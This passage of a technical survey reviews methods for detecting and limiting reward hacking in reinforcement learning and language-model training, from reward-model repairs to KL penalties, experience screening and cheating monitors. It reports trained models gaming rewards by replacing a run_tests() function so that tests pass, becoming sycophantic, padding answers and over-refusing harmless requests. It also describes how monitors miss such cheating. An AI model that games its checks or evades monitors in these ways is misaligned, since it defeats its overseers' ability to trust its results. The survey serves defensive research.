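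They tested this in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The learned reward came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that also uses the agent's attempts as negative examples but takes whole expert demonstrations as positive ones. To measure the harm, they used the true reward to remove successful attempts from the negative examples, but never gave that reward to the agent. The table shows success rates after training with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, 1/64 of the number an agent needs to solve these tasks by copying the expert directly.

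| Negative examples for the classifier | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent copies the expert) | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| All of the agent's attempts | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Only the agent's real failures | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Attempts with swapped instructions, plus unfinished demonstrations | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

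The last row shows the researchers' practical fix, since a developer who had the true reward would not need a classifier. They pair each attempt with a different instruction chosen at random. An agent that went to the yellow key almost certainly failed to "go to the red ball", so the pair is a reliable negative example even if the agent did what it was originally told. A second classifier learns to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and the agent's reward is the average of the two classifiers' outputs.

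On the hardest task, this beat using the true reward to remove the successes, by 98.2% to 66.7%, so avoiding mislabeled successes can't be the whole explanation. The swapped instructions probably also force the classifier to use the instruction.

The repair can reintroduce false positives. In one variant, the researchers swapped the instructions on the expert's demonstrations instead, so the classifier never saw the agent's behavior. With the full set of demonstrations, the agent's success rate on the hardest task was 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited the classifier's mistakes. Adding the second classifier raised the rate to 99.6%. The method also needs a task with many possible instructions. For a task with only one instruction, the researchers trained the agent on a broader set of tasks that included it.

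### Searching for answers that the reward model overrates

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, starts by reversing every preference in the training data and training a language model on the result, so that it tends to write bad answers. When this model writes, the search considers its five most probable next tokens at each step and picks the one that maximises

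$$r(x,y_{\text{so far}})+\alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{bad}}(\text{token})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the answer so far, and the second keeps the text readable. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. If this bad answer scores higher than the good answer in the original data, the researchers add the pair to the training data with the good answer marked as preferred. They find underrated good answers in the same way, but they use a model trained on the original preferences and pick tokens that lower the score.

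In one example, a user asks what to put in somebody's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 3.2 to an answer suggesting glitter and 0.7 to one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. A wordy, misspelled refusal got −3.6, although it was harmless.

The researchers searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that they considered most influential. The variants added about 10% to the data, increasing one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The researchers then trained a new reward model from scratch. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so these changes could be due to chance. Continuing to train the old reward model on the new pairs alone cut accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

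To test robustness, the researchers made answers wordier, capitalised or repeated harmful words, or misspelled them. The new reward model's accuracy fell less than the old one's on average, though slightly more with capitalisation. By the paper's definition, the test alters only the preferred answers, so it shows that good answers lose less reward but not whether bad answers gain less.

The search was also weaker at finding false positives. Simpler methods, such as random changes to the text, found overrated bad answers about as well, and REFORM's clear advantage was in finding underrated good ones. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more false positives but made the text less readable. Policies trained on the new reward model produced slightly less harmful answers than those trained on the old one, as scored by Gemini.

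### Training a detector against a cheating policy

REFORM searches for exploits once, and the reward model must then withstand whatever the policy does next. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead search by training two models against each other. They freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train a policy, the *Hacker*, to score highly without being caught by a detector, the *Auditor*. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The two train in turn, and the Auditor also trains on a store of older exploits that it had missed, so that it doesn't forget them.

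Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the researchers rate how suspicious each one is:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the gap between the scores of the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G=2$. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same way as the preferred answer does, with $C=0.9$, then $S$ is only 0.2. If $C=0.1$, then $S$ is 1.8, and the Hacker's answer is a likely exploit.

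The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=2$, an answer keeps 79% of its reward if the Auditor assigns it an 89% probability of being genuine, and 4% if the probability is 21%. This works only if scores are positive. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, and an exploit with a score of −3 and a 21% probability of being genuine would rise to −0.13, so a developer may need to shift the scores first.

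The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and gaming is the share of programs that GPT-4 classified as cheating on their tests.

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
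| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped, but the Auditor helped more with the same data. The more likely of two explanations is that the Auditor uses more information than the score. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that the policy can get around a reward model that is retrained only once, whereas the Auditor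 checks answers throughout training. This is less likely because the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains.

On the same kind of answers, the Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of each group. The paper also reports an AUC, the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, of 0.79 to 0.84. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results probably come from different sets of answers, and the reported AUC may be a better guide to how the Auditor performs on unfiltered answers.

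The Auditor works best on exploits like those it trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut answer length from 347 tokens to 178 on another model, Llama-2-7B, but reduced gaming only from 61% to 48%. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss exploits that follow the same direction as real preferences or that come from flaws in the preference data. Flattery that evaluators reliably prefer would escape detection for both reasons. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations and took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

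### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually on the same preferences but from different random starting points. Developers commonly combine the models' scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ by taking the average $\bar r$, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, $\bar r-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(r)$. Here is a made-up example with four reward models and $\lambda=1$.

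| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Exploits one model | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −4.25 |
| Exploits all four | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.98 |

Averaging reduces the advantage of the answer that exploits one model, but in this case not by enough. The other two rules rank that answer below the honest one. None of the rules helps with the answer that exploits all four models, because all four give it similarly high scores.

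The same limit appears when the errors are random across answers. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $\sigma_o^2$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the error that is independent across models, but not the error they share. If the shared and independent errors each have variance 1, the error variance of the average is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. The shared error can be large because models trained on the same preferences learn the same evaluator mistakes and the same accidental link between length and quality.

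Coste and colleagues showed in 2023 that all three rules could reduce overoptimisation. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members tend to make similar errors.

Later results are consistent with this. In a comparison by Beigi and colleagues, averaging several reward models cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8%, about halfway back to the untrained model's rate, but helpfulness also fell by 12 points. The comparison left out the more cautious rules but included Adv-RM, a 2025 method that finds answers on which reward models disagree and retrains on them. Adv-RM preserved more helpfulness, but sycophancy was still 47.6% and gaming 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that the reward models share from their training data, which Adv-RM cannot find because they cause no disagreement.

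### Limiting or extending what the reward model reads

A reward model might rely less on accidental cues if it had to discard most of what it reads. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with an *information bottleneck*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each input $X$ into a short internal summary $Z$ and scores only the summary. Training aims to maximise

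$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $Y$ is the evaluators' preference, and $I$ is *mutual information*, how much you learn about one quantity from knowing the other, measured in bits. A detail is worth keeping in the summary if the information it provides about the preference exceeds $\beta$ times the number of bits needed to store it. With $\beta=0.05$, a detail that takes 4 bits to store is worth keeping if it provides more than $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ bits about the preference.

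The bottleneck therefore removes details that barely help predict the labels, but keeps misleading ones that predict them well. If longer answers usually won in the training data, length helps predict preferences and takes little space to store. Likewise, if a reward model had learned to treat apologies as corrections, the bottleneck would not push it to ignore apologies.

In the earlier comparison, InfoRM cut sycophancy to 43.7% and answer length to 206 tokens, which was better than averaging reward models, but it had the lowest helpfulness of any reinforcement learning method. The team that ran the comparison had a competing method, which it probably tuned more carefully than InfoRM.

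InfoRM's summaries can also help to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers, which they identified with GPT-4, lay far from the answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning. They measure this with the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

where $z$ is the summary of an answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original answers' summaries. This is the ordinary squared distance, adjusted for how much the original answers vary in each direction. If the summaries are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary answers lie beyond a known cutoff, so a policy with 20% of its answers beyond it has changed a great deal. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. But an answer can also be unusual because the policy has learned something new and useful, so a developer should look at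 some outliers before assuming that they are exploits. Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty on the policy.

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach by giving the reward model more input. Their system, R2M, adds a small module that reads the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally as it writes. These states change with the policy, so they may help the reward model adapt to it. After each policy update, the system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trains the module and the final scoring layer to widen the gap between them. An extra term in the training objective encourages larger differences among the scores in each group of answers. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the added computation small.

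Adding the module without training it lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to about 69%. Training it alongside the policy raised accuracy to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. With GRPO, the larger policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 29.5% to 35.6%, and its answers got shorter. Updating the scoring layer but not the hidden states raised the win rate to just 32.0%.

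However, R2M gets no new labels, since its training pairs come from its own scores. If its errors are random, the top answer in a group is usually better than the bottom one, so most pairs are correct and can improve the model. But if the top answer is an exploit that the model overrates, the update widens its lead over better answers. Gains in average accuracy don't show that this is rare, and Huang and colleagues did not plant a known flaw to see whether R2M would amplify it.

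### Recovering the reward from the trained policy

The methods so far start from the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from the trained policy to the reward it appears to follow. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, the ideal trained policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

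The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question, so an answer that training made 20 times more common must have a reward $3\beta$ higher than one whose frequency didn't change. To estimate $R$, the researchers train a network to score an answer from the trained policy higher than four answers from the original policy.

In tests on policies whose reward models were known, the recovered reward ranked answers much as the real one did, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and the two shared 89% to 93% of the answers in their top tenths. Different rewards can lead to the same policy, so the method finds a reward that explains the policy's behavior but may not be the one used to train it.

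The researchers then split each score from the recovered reward into a sum of feature contributions. They do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Using a small set of known hacked answers, they flag any feature that raises those answers' scores and contributes at least two standard deviations more to them than to answers in general. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, which, judging by GPT-4o's descriptions, mostly represented verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious policy, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

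Finally, the researchers continue training the policy on a reward that leaves these features out or subtracts their contribution. The table shows the version that subtracts it. The true score comes from a separate reward model that they treat as correct.

| Reward used in training | True score | Learned score minus true score | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
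| Ordinary reward model | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Recovered reward, minus the flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The method needs about 100 to 500 hacked answers for each kind of hacking, so somebody must already know what to look for. It also works only after training, and it cannot reveal an exploit that the policy never learned, even if the next policy trained on the same reward model would find it. A flagged feature can also be useful in some answers. For example, subtracting the contribution of caveats penalises essential ones as well as padding. The refusal rates suggest that this did little harm in the study's own tests.

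### What each repair has to trust

All of these methods need some information that the developer treats as correct, and its source largely determines which false positives they can remove.

| Repair | Trusted information beyond the original preferences | False positives likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | New judgements throughout training | Answers that fool the evaluators |
| Agent's attempts as failures | Examples of success, in place of preferences | Behavior that resembles the success examples |
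| REFORM | The assumption that a model trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers | Exploits that the search misses |
| Auditor | Checks that the preferred answers are really good | Exploits that resemble preferred answers |
| Ensemble | None | Errors that all the reward models share |
| InfoRM | None | Misleading cues that predict the labels well |
| R2M | None | Exploits that already score highest |
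| IR³ | 100 to 500 known hacked answers | Kinds of hacking that nobody has labeled |

The three methods that use no additional trusted information can correct mistakes caused by noise or poor generalisation, but they can't detect a wrong preference that is consistent throughout the data. Fresh labels from better-informed evaluators can reveal such errors, but they cost the most, and a random sample of the policy's answers may contain few exploits.

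Combining methods might reduce that cost. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having human evaluators check the answers their search finds, which would focus the evaluators' time on cases where the reward model is probably wrong. They did not test this, and it would still depend on the evaluators recognising bad answers.

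## Limiting how far the agent can exploit the errors that remain

A repaired reward model still makes mistakes, and the developer usually doesn't know where they are. She can keep the reward model as it is and change the training so that the policy gains less from those mistakes. This usually requires something she trusts, such as a well-behaved starting policy or a few hundred examples whose true rewards she knows.

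### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The standard method is the KL penalty that developers subtract from the reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

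where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. By the formula that IR³ uses, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, apart from a constant factor for each question.

Suppose an honest answer makes up 50% of the starting policy's output and an exploit that scores 2 points higher makes up 0.1%. With $\beta=1$, training makes the exploit 7.4 times more common relative to the honest answer, so it remains rare. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is about 22,000, and the exploit outnumbers the honest answer 44 to 1. The penalty holds back a rare answer that really is better just as much, so raising $\beta$ to suppress exploits also gives up real improvements.

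The penalty protects least against exploits that the starting policy already uses. The robot in the drawer experiments opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its attempts before training, so a policy that always opened it would have a KL divergence of only about 2 from the starting policy. For an exploit that started at one in a million attempts, the divergence would be 13.8. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail even against very rare exploits.

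### Counting the states an agent visits

An agent that acts hundreds of times can drift far through small changes in its action probabilities, whereas a chatbot that gives a single answer can't drift very far unless the probabilities of its answers change substantially. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, trained on a flawed reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stayed close to the starting policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

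Small changes at each step can add up. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance per step of going through a one-way door, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014, but over 200 steps the robot's chance of having gone through the door rises from 18% to 87%.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure* $\mu$, the share of its time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

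$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the starting one is 0 if they behave identically. If the new policy does only things that took up 1% of the starting policy's time, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is 99. If those things took up a millionth of the time, it is nearly a million. The corresponding KL divergences are 4.6 and 13.8, so the chi-squared divergence penalises unfamiliar behavior much more heavily.

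Suppose that the learned reward $\tilde R$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward $R$ on the starting policy's behavior. Let $J$ be a policy's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a reward under the starting policy $\pi_0$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}\right)$$

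For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy's learned reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.375. The method maximises the learned reward minus a penalty based on the square root in this formula. To set the penalty from the theory, a developer must estimate the correlation, which requires some true rewards for the starting policy's behavior.

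Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for a large system, so the researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and base the penalty on its output. They tested the method in five settings. In four, the flawed reward was hand-written. In the fifth, a chatbot, it came from a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table shows the median true reward after training across five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

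| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato watering | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

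Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started. The penalty on actions prevented this in four of the settings and nearly did so in the insulin task, but it produced no real improvement in the insulin or pandemic tasks. The penalty on states and actions captured most of the possible gain in the insulin task and very little of it in the pandemic task. These are best-case results, since the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward.

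The chatbot results differ by less than the variation between runs. For a chatbot that gives one answer, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect any later situation. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

For some tasks, no penalty strength works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four simulated grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. With the chi-squared penalty and one method of turning the agents' learned values into actions, they found such a strength in all ten runs in one world and in none of the runs in the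 other three. With another method, they found one in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four worlds.

For example, suppose the policy trained on the true reward earns 10 points more learned reward than the starting policy, at a distance of 2 from it, and the hacking policy earns 30 points more, at a distance of 4. For the policy trained on the true reward to score highest after the penalty, the penalty must be below 5 points per unit of distance to beat the starting policy and above 10 to beat the hacking policy, so no value works.

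### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues propose modification-considering value learning (MCVL), which decides which experiences the agent may learn from rather than limiting how far the policy can move. It suits agents that learn from a stored memory of what they did, as many robots do. As the agent trains, it fits a reward model $R_\psi$ to the rewards it has received and learns an estimate $Q_\theta$ of how much reward will follow from each action.

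When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the system makes two copies of the agent. One copy trains for a while with the new experience in its memory, and the other trains for just as long without it. The system then runs both copies for $n$ steps and scores each run with the reward model and the estimate as they stood before the new experience:

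$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{n}Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

The agent keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy, and discards it otherwise.

In one of the grid worlds, the agent's real task is to push a box upwards, but a faulty button at the bottom gives 5 points. Pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. The copy that learns about the button keeps returning to it, and since the old reward model doesn't include the 5 points, it gives this copy a lower score. The agent therefore discards the experience. In a version where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with moving the box, the agent kept those experiences and learned the best policy.

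In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL agents did about as well on the true objective as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned the exploits. On the robot tasks, MCVL training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The agent must start with some experience that contains no reward hacking. Random movements were enough for the robots, because the exploits were hard to trigger by accident. For the grid worlds, the researchers built copies with the exploit removed, which required knowing the exploit in advance. In the box task, 300 training steps in the safe copy were enough in every run, but with no safe training the agent hacked as an ordinary agent does. In another grid world, where a bucket makes the agent see every tomato as watered, MCVL also needed a model of how the world really changes, which the agent's own observations could not provide.

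Much of the benefit seems to come from this clean experience. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the check and trained agents on a frozen reward model fitted to that experience, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered where the frozen model contained errors.

The researchers also prove that if the agent's estimate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience cannot lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ compared with ignoring it. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the reward model. They mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the reward model has already learned to give high reward for the boosts, the check won't prevent the exploit. The same would presumably happen with a reward model that had learned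 from its evaluators to overrate flattery.

### Discounting fragile updates

With language models, a developer can apply a similar idea to each answer. Whether an answer becomes more or less common depends on the sign of its advantage, so Ono and colleagues ask how easily an error in the reward model could have flipped that sign. A reward model usually ends in a layer that multiplies its internal representation of an answer, $h_j$, by a list of weights. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign for answer $j$ is

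$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage and $\bar h$ is the average representation of the answers to the same question. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.6, but the first is at a distance of 2 from the group's average and the second is at a distance of 10. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.3 and 0.06. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the first answer keeps two thirds of its advantage, while the second's advantage becomes negative, so training makes the second answer less common. The method sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen share of answers have a $\Delta$ below it.

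An unusual answer therefore loses its credit when its advantage is small, but not when it is large. If the second answer had an advantage of 6, $\Delta$ would be 0.6 and the answer would keep 83% of its advantage. An exploit that the reward model greatly overrates would count as reliable.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarising text and following instructions, using a stronger model in place of the true reward. The table shows how often that model preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person.

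| | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Three reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
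| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, while AdvPO lowers the reward for uncertain answers and needs the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings tested, including two that the table leaves out. Its gains were largest where the reward model was small or had few preferences to learn from, and they nearly disappeared for the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries. The method added almost no training time.

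SignCert-PO needs neither seed data nor access to the reward model's training data. However, Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method that gave the best results according to the stronger model. A developer without such a model would need some trusted comparisons to choose settings. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a very small penalty, $\beta=0.001$, the true reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO.

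### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before the true reward falls. In Ono and colleagues' summary task with Pythia 1B, the true reward under ordinary training peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined. Stopping at that peak would still have produced a worse policy than SignCert-PO had at the end of its run.

To decide when to stop training, the developer needs a trusted judge to evaluate a sample of answers at each checkpoint, or a substitute such as the self-internalisation gap. Stopping at the peak in true performance doesn't remove exploits the policy has already learned, such as opening the wrong drawer.

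### Trusting the score less when choosing an answer

With best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer can limit exploitation without any further training, either by choosing from fewer answers or by giving the score less weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do the latter. They choose answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

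where $p$ is the language model's own probability for the answer. Here a larger $\beta$ means more trust in the reward model, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ means more trust in the language model.

Suppose the language model gives a right answer 60% probability and a wrong one 40%, but the reward model scores the wrong one a point higher. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the system chooses the wrong answer 64% of the time. Either lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 or raising $\alpha$ to 3 reduces this to 45%. When there are many possible answers, the system samples a limited number from the language model and chooses among them with adjusted weights.

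The researchers set the weights using 200 questions for which they knew the true reward. In one test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures. It got 66.1% right when it always gave its most probable answer. When the researchers paired it with simulated reward models of varying accuracy, the combination generally did at least as well as either model alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the level of guessing, the best $\beta$ was negative, because a high score then suggested a wrong answer. HedgeTune, an earlier method, keeps $\alpha$ at 1 and doesn't allow a negative $\beta$, so it can only ignore such a reward model.

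A second test used no separate reward model. It scored answers to school maths problems with a weighted combination of the probabilities that four small language models gave them. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote the answers, choosing the one with the highest score raised accuracy from 44.1% to 66.0%, compared with 63.2% for the best ordinary best-of-$n$ method. When the strongest of the four models wrote the answers, the weighted method reached 84.3% and best-of-$n$ reached 84.5%.

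The simulated reward models apparently made mistakes at random, so these tests provide little evidence about a reward model with a loophole. Because the weights are the same for every answer, they can reduce the system's reliance on the reward model overall, but they can't discount only the answers that exploit it.

### Adding a monitor that looks for cheating

A developer who knows roughly what cheating looks like can add a second model to watch for it. *Steering RL Training* tests this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with medium and hard programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check each program. But a program could replace that function with its own version that did nothing, and still earn full credit. The untrained model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every unprotected run, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and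 the trained models then cheated on 79% of the test problems.

The researchers tried two responses to a flagged attempt. A *penalty* subtracts as much reward as a correct program earns, and *screening* leaves the attempt out of the update. With an exact monitor, which compared the result with the real tests, models trained with penalties cheated on about 0% of problems, and models trained with screening cheated on 0.9%. They also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

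Screening probably worked slightly less well because some correct programs also replaced the test function. Those programs still earned reward, so replacing the function became more common, and cheating increased slightly as a result.

Real monitors make mistakes, which the researchers simulated by flipping some of the exact monitor's verdicts. They also tried two learned monitors. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the program and answered yes or no. They ran each setup three times.

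The penalty usually suppressed cheating better than screening at the same accuracy. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but in only one penalty run. Screening preserved programming ability better, by an average of 2.3 points. Programming ability was higher with more accurate monitors, but the amount of cheating had no clear link to accuracy. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalty runs learned to cheat, while one of the three runs with a simulated 90%-accurate monitor did. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it still caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. That was enough for the penalty to work, but two of Haiku's three screening runs learned to cheat.

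### The monitor as part of the reward

A monitor that changes the reward is a learned reward, no matter how the original score is produced. If it misses a cheating attempt, that attempt keeps its undeserved credit, so the miss acts as a false positive. If it flags an honest attempt (a *false alarm*), training punishes honest work.

In the table's made-up example, a correct program and a cheating one each earn 1, and an ordinary failure earns 0. The monitor flags 90% of cheating attempts and 20% of honest ones.

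| Average reward | No monitor | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary failure | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Cheating | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

With a penalty of 1, cheating still earns more than ordinary failure. Early in training, nearly all honest attempts fail, so cheating scores above average and training reinforces it. The run with the 90% monitor learned to cheat this way, after the monitor missed a few cheating attempts and they earned full credit. A penalty of 2 makes cheating the worst option, but each false alarm then takes twice as much reward from an honest attempt.

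Like other errors in a learned reward, false alarms do more damage when they are systematic. If the monitor tends to flag long programs, for example, training discourages length even when it is harmless. *Steering RL Training* offers a related explanation for the loss of programming ability: GRPO gives one reward to the whole program, so part of a penalty may fall on good code.

Screening can go wrong when the monitor flags too much. In one run, the probe removed more than half of the attempts. Correct programs were rare, so the few cheating attempts it missed made up most of what the model learned from.

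Some other methods work better when they screen out experiences instead of penalizing them. In MCVL, giving rejected experiences a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them, because the punished experiences stayed in the agent's memory and discouraged the exploit. The copy of the agent used in the next check then no longer learned the exploit, so the check couldn't detect it.

### Policies that learn the monitor's flaws

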